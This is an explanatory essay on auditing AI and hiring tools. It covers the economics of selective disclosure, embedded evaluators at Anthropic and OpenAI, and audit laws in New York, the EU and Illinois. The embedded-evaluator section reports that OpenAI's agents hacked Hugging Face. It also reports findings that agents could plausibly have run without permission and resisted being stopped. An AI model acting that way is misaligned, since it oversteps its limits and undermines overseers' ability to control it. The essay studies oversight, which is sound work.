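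The same reasoning applies to audits. Suppose auditors give five hiring tools scores of one, two, three, four and five, and employers know that all five developers have their results. If no developer published, employers would expect each tool to score three, the average. The developers with a four and a five would publish to show that their tools were better. The remaining tools would then average two, so the developer with a three would publish as well. That would leave an average of 1.5, so the developer with a two would also publish. Only the developer with a one would have no reason to publish. Economists call this process unravelling.

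In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism" about anything the salesman leaves out, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom made clear that this depends on the strong assumption that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something.

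Unravelling can also stop early when buyers have only a few options, as *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains. Suppose employers buy any tool they expect to score at least three. If all five developers keep quiet, the expected score is exactly three and employers buy all the tools, so the developer whose tool scores five gains nothing by publishing.

Publishing can also harm the developer, for instance by revealing trade secrets. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that such harm prevents unravelling only if it outweighs what the seller would gain by disclosing. A developer can usually redact its secrets, so they are a weak excuse for publishing nothing.

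### When nobody knows whether there was an audit

Silence is harder to interpret if the developer may have nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) sought to explain why managers withhold facts that competitors could not use. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), one of his explanations is that a manager with bad news can pretend to have no news, and shareholders cannot prove otherwise.

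Now suppose the example includes five more tools that were never audited, also with an average quality of three, and employers can't tell which silent developers have had an audit. The developers with a three, four or five still publish. The seven tools without a published report have an average quality of about 2.6, so the developer with a two does better by withholding its report and being mistaken for one that never had an audit.

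Auditors also make mistakes. In an invented example, 50 of 100 audited products are sound and 50 are flawed. Auditors give a favourable report to 90 per cent of the sound products and 20 per cent of the flawed ones. Another 100 products, half of them sound, have not been audited.

| | Sound | Flawed | Chance that a product is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable audit | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| Unfavourable audit | 5 | 40 | 11% |
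| No audit | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| No published report (the two rows above combined) | 55 | 90 | 38% |

If a product was audited only once, a favourable report raises the chance that it is sound from 50 to 82 per cent, even if the developer could have withheld the report. If developers publish only favourable reports, outsiders who know that a product was audited can infer from silence that the report was unfavourable. The chance that the product is sound is then 11 per cent, and the developer gains nothing by hiding the result.

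If outsiders cannot tell which products have been audited, a product with no published report has a 38 per cent chance of being sound, as far as they can judge. A developer that hides an unfavourable report therefore makes its product look more than three times as likely to be sound as it is. This harms developers that never had an audit, because outsiders lower their estimate for those products from 50 to 38 per cent. Unfavourable reports are easier to hide when audits are rare. If only one product in ten had been audited, the estimate for a product with no published report would be 48 per cent, and outsiders would learn almost nothing from the lack of a report.

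Real people may be even easier to mislead. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran an experiment in which one player could show private information to another or withhold it. The informed players showed good news and hid bad news. Many of the players on the other side were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. An employer choosing a hiring tool gets little such feedback, because it seldom finds out how rejected applicants would have done.

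### Hiring three auditors and publishing one report

A developer can also have several audits done and publish only the best. Suppose it hires three auditors who have the same error rates as before and make mistakes independently. At least one report will be favourable 99.9 per cent of the time if the product is sound and 48.8 per cent of the time if it is flawed, since all three auditors will reject a flawed product only 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If the developer publishes one favourable report and hides the rest, the chance that the product is sound is 67 per cent, but readers who think there was only one audit will put it at 82 per cent.

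The chance that the product is sound is 99 per cent if all three reports were favourable, 72 per cent if two were, and 7 per cent if only one was. Outsiders who can't see the hidden reports may not be able to tell which case applies, because the published page could be identical in all three.

Milgrom studied a related problem, in which a buyer has time to hear only a few of a salesman's facts. The salesman presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer allows for this. But Milgrom's buyer knows how many facts the salesman has to choose from, while people reading an audit report usually don't know how many auditors the developer tried.

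The loss is smaller if auditors tend to make the same mistakes. If all three used the same test and always agreed, hiring two more would not help a developer with a flawed product, and the figure would remain 82 per cent. Developers can also choose a favourable scope instead of a favourable auditor, for example by having ten products checked privately and inviting a public audit of the one that did best. ORCAA asked HireVue for a difficult case to avoid a flattering choice, but readers had to trust that HireVue had picked one.

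### What the example assumes

The percentages depend on how common sound products are. If only 20 in 100 were sound, a favourable report from a single auditor would raise the chance that a product was sound to 53 per cent, not 82. The percentages also depend on how often auditors are wrong, and nobody has reliable figures on that for ethical audits of AI. If an auditor passed 60 per cent of flawed products, the 82 per cent would fall to 60, even with the original share of sound products.

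The example also assumes that audited and unaudited products are equally good. Developers who are confident in their products may be more eager for an audit, in which case unaudited products are worse on average and silence is more suspicious than 38 per cent suggests. Other developers may seek an audit because they are in trouble, as HireVue was after bad publicity and a complaint to an American regulator, which would have the opposite effect.

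Finally, "sound" and "flawed" are simplifications. A hiring tool may treat men and women equally and still be unfair to people with a stammer. Even a completely reliable favourable report applies only to what the auditors examined.

### Registering audits in advance

Outsiders could interpret a missing report much better if developers had to register each audit publicly before it began. The entry would list the developer, the product and its version, the auditor, the criterion, the scope and the date the report is due. It would also include any exit clause that lets the developer block publication. If the developer used the clause, the auditors would add that fact and the date to the entry.

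Registration would lower the figure for silence from 38 per cent to 11 per cent, and it would reveal when a developer had tried three auditors. *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, a later paper by Dye, supports the idea. In it, a firm withholds less the more likely investors are to find out whether it has received information.

Facebook's civil rights audit suggests that outside pressure can make a critical report hard to withhold. The company commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, who would have noticed if no report had appeared. In the final report, published in July 2020, the auditors called some of Facebook's decisions about President Trump's posts "significant setbacks for civil rights". But a company that has to publish can still delay a report or narrow its scope, as human rights groups accused Facebook's executives of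 doing with a separate assessment of the company's effects in India.

HireVue has done something close to registration. On the day it published ORCAA's report, Zuloaga (2021) wrote in *Industry leadership* that the company had hired several auditors and would release the results of each. In January 2023, HireVue (2023) announced new audits by DCI Consulting Group as they were starting. It listed the groups the audits would compare, including combinations of race and gender, and promised to post the results on its website once the audit was complete. This is much better than announcing an audit after seeing the result. But the promise had no deadline, so a company could leave the audit unfinished and publish nothing without breaking it. A register also needs to be run by someone other than the developer, who could otherwise delete an awkward entry.

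Developers could get round a register by calling the first attempt a "review" and registering an audit only if the review went well. The register's rules should therefore require them to list any outside assessment of the same question in, say, the previous two years. Some would lie, but an auditor or former employee could then expose a specific false statement.

### The case for exit clauses

The best argument for exit clauses is that some audits would not happen without them. O'Neil told The Markup that the most common reason she loses work is that lawyers fear an audit will find a problem the company cannot fix, leaving it without "plausible deniability". An exit clause only partly removes this fear, since the company would still know about the problem and a court might order it to hand over the report.

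The example shows why developers would want the clause anyway. A developer that doesn't know whether its product is sound has a 55 per cent chance of a favourable report. If it must publish whatever the auditors find, outsiders' confidence in the product will rise to 82 per cent or fall to 11. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average is 50, so the developer has paid for an audit and can expect no gain in reputation. If it can hide a bad result among the unaudited products, confidence falls only to 38 per cent in the worse case, and the average is 62.

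The extra 12 points come entirely from developers that have had no audit, whose products outsiders now trust less. Some of them would probably commission audits in response, which is good for the public. As audits spread, hiding a bad report would also become harder. If 90 per cent of products had been audited, for example, outsiders should put the chance that a product with no published report is sound at only 19 per cent.

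A withheld audit can also do some good if the developer repairs the fault. According to Brookings, Amazon found that its own tool for rating CVs was biased against women and eventually shut it down, and the public learned of this only years later from a reporter. But Amazon did not need an exit clause to do this. A developer that wants private advice can hire consultants and agree that nothing will be published. An exit clause also lets the developer advertise a good result, and that option makes the published reports less reliable.

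Some auditors refuse terms much milder than an exit clause. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the auditing company Parity, told The Markup that she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before public release. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, would go further and require companies to disclose audit reports as they do financial statements.

A reasonable compromise for voluntary audits is to let the developer withdraw freely until the auditors begin their main tests, and to publish the findings of any audit that continues past that point. A developer that withdraws before anyone knows the result has no bad result to hide, so the register can record the withdrawal without making the product look worse than it is. The pymetrics contract came close to this, since the company would have had to cancel before it could know the results.

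## What happened when AI companies let evaluators work inside them?

In 2026 leading AI companies began to allow something close to embedded assessments, in which outsiders have access like an employee's. These assessments examined safety, a narrower subject than a product's ethics. The evaluators wanted to know whether AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, might act against their developer's wishes, whether the developer would notice, and how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. They did not ask whether a product treated people fairly or whether people had agreed to the use of their data. But as in an ethical audit, the evaluators saw private material and accepted limits on what they could publish.

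The evaluation organisation Apollo Research argues for letting evaluators work inside AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, when the company may already have been using it internally for a long time. The danger can also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that testing the final model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

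METR is funded by donations but accepts access and free use of models from AI companies. It did several projects of this kind in 2026, and four of them show how much the terms can vary. It sent one employee to test the monitoring of agents at Anthropic (METR, 2026). It studied four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It then investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Finally, it spent the late summer and autumn at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

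| Company and dates | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | One METR employee, three weeks | Part of the systems for monitoring and securing agents; staff to answer questions | Full report not public |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | Two-month assessment period | Internal models and selected private information | Companies approved the private evidence |
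| OpenAI, July and August | Two people from METR and one from Redwood, six days | Agents' behaviour, mostly from 7 to 13 July | Company could redact almost any non-public information |
| Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, eleven weeks | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews | Company could redact any non-public information |

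### One person at Anthropic

David Rein, the METR employee who went to Anthropic in March, wrote a 26-page report for the company. Some of his METR colleagues received a redacted copy. METR reported in a short public post that he had found several new weaknesses, that Anthropic had repaired some of them, and that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. In May, METR published his conclusions at greater length, including some unflattering ones.

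This was staged disclosure, though METR's post gave no timetable. Delaying disclosure is easy to defend for security weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one fault within a day of Rein discovering it.

The arrangement was weaker as a check on Rein himself. His colleagues could have checked his reasoning for mistakes, but only from the redacted copy. METR also did not explain in its post who decided on the redactions or whether Anthropic refused him anything.

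In the same post, METR invited other AI developers to contact it about similar exercises, so it had a reason not to offend the company hosting it.

### Four companies in one report

The *Frontier Risk Report* was only partly an embedded assessment. It used Rein's findings, but most of its private material was shared voluntarily by the four companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished facts, such as how their staff used those models. METR could also read the models' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The report also drew on METR's own tests of public models and on the companies' published documents.

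METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence it used publicly, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Overall, METR found that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale. It separately examined how well the agents could have resisted attempts to stop them.

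Because each company read METR's view of it before deciding which facts to release, there was a risk that it would approve only the reassuring ones. There is no evidence that any of the four did so, and METR told readers that some context was missing. A joint report may make such refusals harder, since a company that released much less than its competitors might have to explain why.

An embedded evaluator can notice a system that nobody mentioned and ask to see it, whereas an evaluator who receives a selection of documents has to guess what is missing. This advantage remains even if the company keeps the same control over publication.

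### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine how its agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They took no payment from OpenAI for it, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

The original plan was for two days at OpenAI. The company invited the investigators back twice to examine more data and run more experiments, because the data behind their earlier drafts had been too limited. This was useful, and it also shows how much a short visit can miss. If OpenAI had held them to two days, they would have had to publish with the gaps or not publish at all.

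OpenAI chose the period that the outside investigators examined. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives 7 to 13 July as the dates that the company "defined as in-scope". On 26 August the investigators published a 91-page analysis and OpenAI published its own 37-page report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), only OpenAI's report covered the full story from before the attack to the days after it. Outsiders had therefore checked what the agents did during one important week, but readers depended mostly on OpenAI for what led up to it and how the company reacted.

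The agreement let OpenAI redact almost anything that was not already public, but it seems to have redacted little that mattered. The investigators stated at the top of their report that, apart from cases they had noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces part of the report.

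That materiality statement is helpful, but it applies only to evidence the investigators had seen, so readers cannot learn from it whether records from June would have changed the conclusions. A company that controls the dates of an investigation may have little need to redact the report.

OpenAI also let outsiders return. In October, METR announced in its *Updates* that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, much as Rein had done at Anthropic.

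### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had a similarly broad right to redact METR's November report, and used it much more. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

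METR took no payment for this work either, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. This is a good reason, since a report on the dangers of faster AI development shouldn't help other companies speed up. But the agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, so readers have to trust that it removed only details that could help competitors.

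In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

The missing evidence matters more because METR's conclusion was a judgement. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Readers could more easily have trusted METR to report a single clear measurement correctly. Another team might weigh the ambiguous evidence differently, but no other team can try without the same access.

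METR published an analysis of Anthropic's scores on a combined set of standard tests and showed how much the result changed under different assumptions. Critics can argue with that analysis, but not with the internal data that METR considered more informative.

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative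 than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, so an outsider could not have found a false statement in it. Only someone who had read the private version could see how close the estimate was to two. Anthropic had a right to redact, but METR was still able to publish this criticism. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

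A right to redact is much less harmful than an exit clause, which would have let Anthropic hide the result altogether. But publishing a conclusion without the company's approval is less useful if the company has to approve most of the evidence. Readers who trust METR learned something important in November, but other readers had few ways to check whether METR was right.

### What Amodei and Altman promised

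In September, while METR was already working at Anthropic, Dario Amodei committed the company to giving "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei wanted every leading AI company to do the same, but wrote that Anthropic would start without waiting for the others.

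Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, similarly promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access to its internal tools and systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that their access was close to that of the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis. Both reports are consistent with what happened in November, when METR published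 its conclusion without most of its best evidence.

Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. One of its conditions for independence is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The four agreements differ a good deal. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and imposing cooling-off periods.

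Transluce has published the fullest account of the terms of its access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception in its models, with access due to begin in early December. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It has editorial control of its report and will document its working conditions under the AEF-1 standard.

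Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives, then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so people with authority over the company will see evidence that the public may not, although they belong to the organisation being assessed.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will be able to study at least one. The main argument for embedding evaluators is that they can examine what happens before a release, so this clause keeps from the public some of the evidence that only an embedded evaluator could collect. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027 but has not settled the details with OpenAI.

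*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out terms under which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control. They will publish two reports. In an explanation quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect their ability to judge its work.

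Apollo also accepted an unusual rule about interviews. It can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects the company against an employee who misremembers or repeats gossip. But suppose an engineer told the auditors of the benefits chatbot, working under the same rule, that a manager had known about the bad advice on appeals. Without a document to prove it, they could publish this only if the company confirmed its own misconduct.

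METR has agreed to study undesirable behaviour in models during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR will choose its own priorities within that run. In November, there was only a preliminary agreement for a second METR study, on OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. Its researchers will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer. Goodfire also plans to publish findings, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

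### What the sceptics object to

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators, but argues that the pilot falls short of Altman's September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint to NPR, saying that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation.

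OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That is a fair defence of starting with a small pilot, but assessors still have less access than most employees, who can talk to a colleague without asking permission. Requiring permission is also likely to discourage the most important conversations, because someone who wants to report a manager's misconduct may not want the company to know about the conversation beforehand.

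Developers have reasons for caution. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Given such risks, OpenAI can reasonably ask evaluators to use OpenAI devices on its premises, but the risks are a weaker reason for restricting whom evaluators talk to there.

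Gyges objects to the choice of METR, arguing that it is too close to Anthropic and too small to check the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to disqualify itself under the rules for financial auditors, who generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated.

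Gyges wrote this in mid-September, before METR published its November findings. Those findings are some evidence against the charge, because METR criticised Anthropic's public wording and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. They don't rule out that friendship influenced the tone or what METR chose to investigate. The objection about size is harder to answer, because the equivalent of two and a half people had eleven weeks to study one question at Anthropic, and Amodei's pledge also covers the company's safety practices, incidents and training.

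More staff might not make the results easier to check. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Another team could repeat METR's analysis of published test scores but would need Anthropic's permission to repeat the rest.

Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, because METR works there only with the company's permission. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor for asking an unwelcome question.

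## What changes when the law requires an audit?

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could work there only because the companies invited them. A law can take away a company's power to refuse, but legislators then have to decide who picks and pays the auditor, what criterion the audit uses, whether the developer must cooperate and what the public gets to read. New York City, the European Union and Illinois have made different choices. The White House has also obtained promises of outside audits without a law.

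### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers in New York City from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer hires and pays the auditor, who must have no financial stake in the company or the outcome. The auditor calculates the same impact ratio as in the pymetrics audit, for each sex, each race and each combination of the two. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

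The law sets no pass mark. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied and may keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The companies that make the tools have no duties under the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that most employers rent their software, and that usually neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the maker's systems and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A compulsory audit in New York can therefore involve less cooperation from the developer than pymetrics gave voluntarily.

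To find out whether employers were obeying the law, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

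The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways, so two could use identical software and only one would need an audit. An employer without a report may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

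An employer with a bad audit can therefore withhold it and look like an employer that never needed one, much as a developer can when audits are voluntary. Some evidence suggests that this happens. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city.

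Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audit results. Wright and colleagues put the city's maximum fine at $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Legislators could make honest reports less risky by protecting employers from lawsuits based on their own audits, but this would also weaken the position of rejected applicants, who may have no other evidence.

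### What the New York reports leave out

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every report they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, after hundreds of hours of searching. The city keeps no public collection, and some employers had erased earlier results by posting new reports at the same web address.

The reports often lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and this can change the result. Suppose a hypothetical tool selects 100 of the 200 men who state their sex and 84 of the 200 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.84. Another 100 applicants, half men and half women, leave the question blank, and the tool selects 30 of these men and 15 of these women. The true rates are then 52 per cent for men and 39.6 per cent for women, and the ratio falls to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found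 that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8 in the real audits.

The law's measure can also differ from how employers use a tool. If the tool scores applicants, the auditor reports what share of each group scored above the median. An employer that interviews only the top tenth could still reject most women even if equal shares of men and women score above the median.

Some of this work is so standardised that software can do it. The auditing firm Eticas, whose founder led the Barcelona audit, built a program to do it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe the program in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, and also point out problems with the law's metrics and data. Automating the arithmetic is sensible, but an employer that buys only the required calculations gets very little of the judgement that an ethical audit needs.

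The latest official review of the law's enforcement was also critical. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the city's enforcement department had missed. The department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). It has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which HireVue hired for its 2023 audits.

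### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors much stronger rights. Its audit rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Under Article 37, each company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company picks the auditor, but must provide the relevant data, open its premises and answer questions.

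Article 37 also restricts business ties between the auditor and the platform. The auditor may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. Its fee may not depend on the result, and it may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules remove some incentives to go easy on the platform, but a new auditor may still do so in the hope of being rehired for up to nine more years.

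Auditors judge platforms against the Act itself, parts of which resemble an ethical standard. Platforms must assess whether their services endanger privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and other fundamental rights, as well as elections, public health and the well-being of children. They must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. An auditor needs ethical judgement to decide, for example, whether a platform has done enough to protect teenagers. The general wording also makes it easy for a lenient auditor to accept weak measures.

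Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act makes staged disclosure a legal duty. The platform must send the completed audit report to the European Commission and the national regulator, then publish it within three months of receiving it. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month to adopt a plan for carrying out the recommendations or justify doing something else.

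The platform may remove confidential information from the public version, along with details that could endanger security or harm users. Regulators still get the full text and the reasons for each removal. This is a better check than a private contract usually provides, because regulators have legal power and can see whether the platform has hidden unfavorable findings. But the public has to rely on them to object.

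The first reports, including FTI Consulting's audit of the social network X, came out in late 2024. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023. In July 2024, before the audit came out, it told the company that, in its preliminary view, X's public archive of advertisements and its restrictions on researchers broke the Act. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly on those grounds. An auditor who is too lenient with a platform therefore risks being publicly contradicted by a regulator that can collect its own evidence, a risk few voluntary auditors face.

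### Illinois and the White House accord

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its law, SB 315, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (Cooley, 2026). Developers of these models with yearly revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year from 2028.

The auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements for a "frontier AI framework", a public document in which the developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks. Developers must follow their frameworks as well as publish them, according to DLA Piper (2026). Legislators chose the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer writes many of the promises in it, much as AstraZeneca wrote its own principles. A developer that expects to break a promise can weaken it beforehand. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes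 that the developer must publish any important change and its justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

The auditor must not have any financial interest in the developer. According to the technology supplier Carahsoft, a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the law also regulates auditors' access.

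The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* gives a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, these are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of the total. The Digital Services Act, by comparison, allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. A large developer with something serious to hide might prefer the Illinois fine to the audit, although refusing the audit would attract attention.

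The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement between the US government and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
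2. An internal team to check that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, to have minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by that same day (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The deadline for hiring an auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor could check the controls against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

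President Trump called the accord morally binding. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution objects that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026). That seems right, since each company chooses its auditor and none of the four layers includes a public report. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors (*Schellman CEO*, 2026). Her firm sells this kind of work, but the accord does leave that question open.

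| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks and pays the auditor | Employer | Platform | Developer | Company |
| Criterion | Impact ratios by sex and race, with no pass mark | The Act's duties, including protection of fundamental rights | The law's requirements for the developer's safety framework | Whether the company's internal controls work |
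| Cooperation | No duty on the tool's maker | Legal duty to provide data, premises and answers | Legal rules on access | Voluntary |
| Publication | Summary on the employer's website | Report without confidential material; full version for regulators | Summary and redacted report | None required |

### What compulsion repairs

A legal duty to cooperate is the clearest improvement on a voluntary audit. METR had to consider whether Anthropic would invite it back, whereas a platform that shuts out its auditor violates the Digital Services Act. But the duty has to fall on whoever holds the evidence. In New York it falls on the employer, although someone else usually owns the code and training data.

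When the law requires audits, outsiders can also learn something from a missing report, provided they know who must have an audit. The European Commission publishes the names of the platforms it has placed under the strictest rules, so anyone can notice a missing report. In Illinois, outsiders should be able to identify most of the developers covered from their revenue and the size of their models. Outsiders can't tell which employers New York's law covers, because that depends on how much weight an employer privately gives to a score. Wright and colleagues suggest covering every system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer does with it. More employers would then have to pay for audits, but they could no longer avoid them by describing their hiring process differently.

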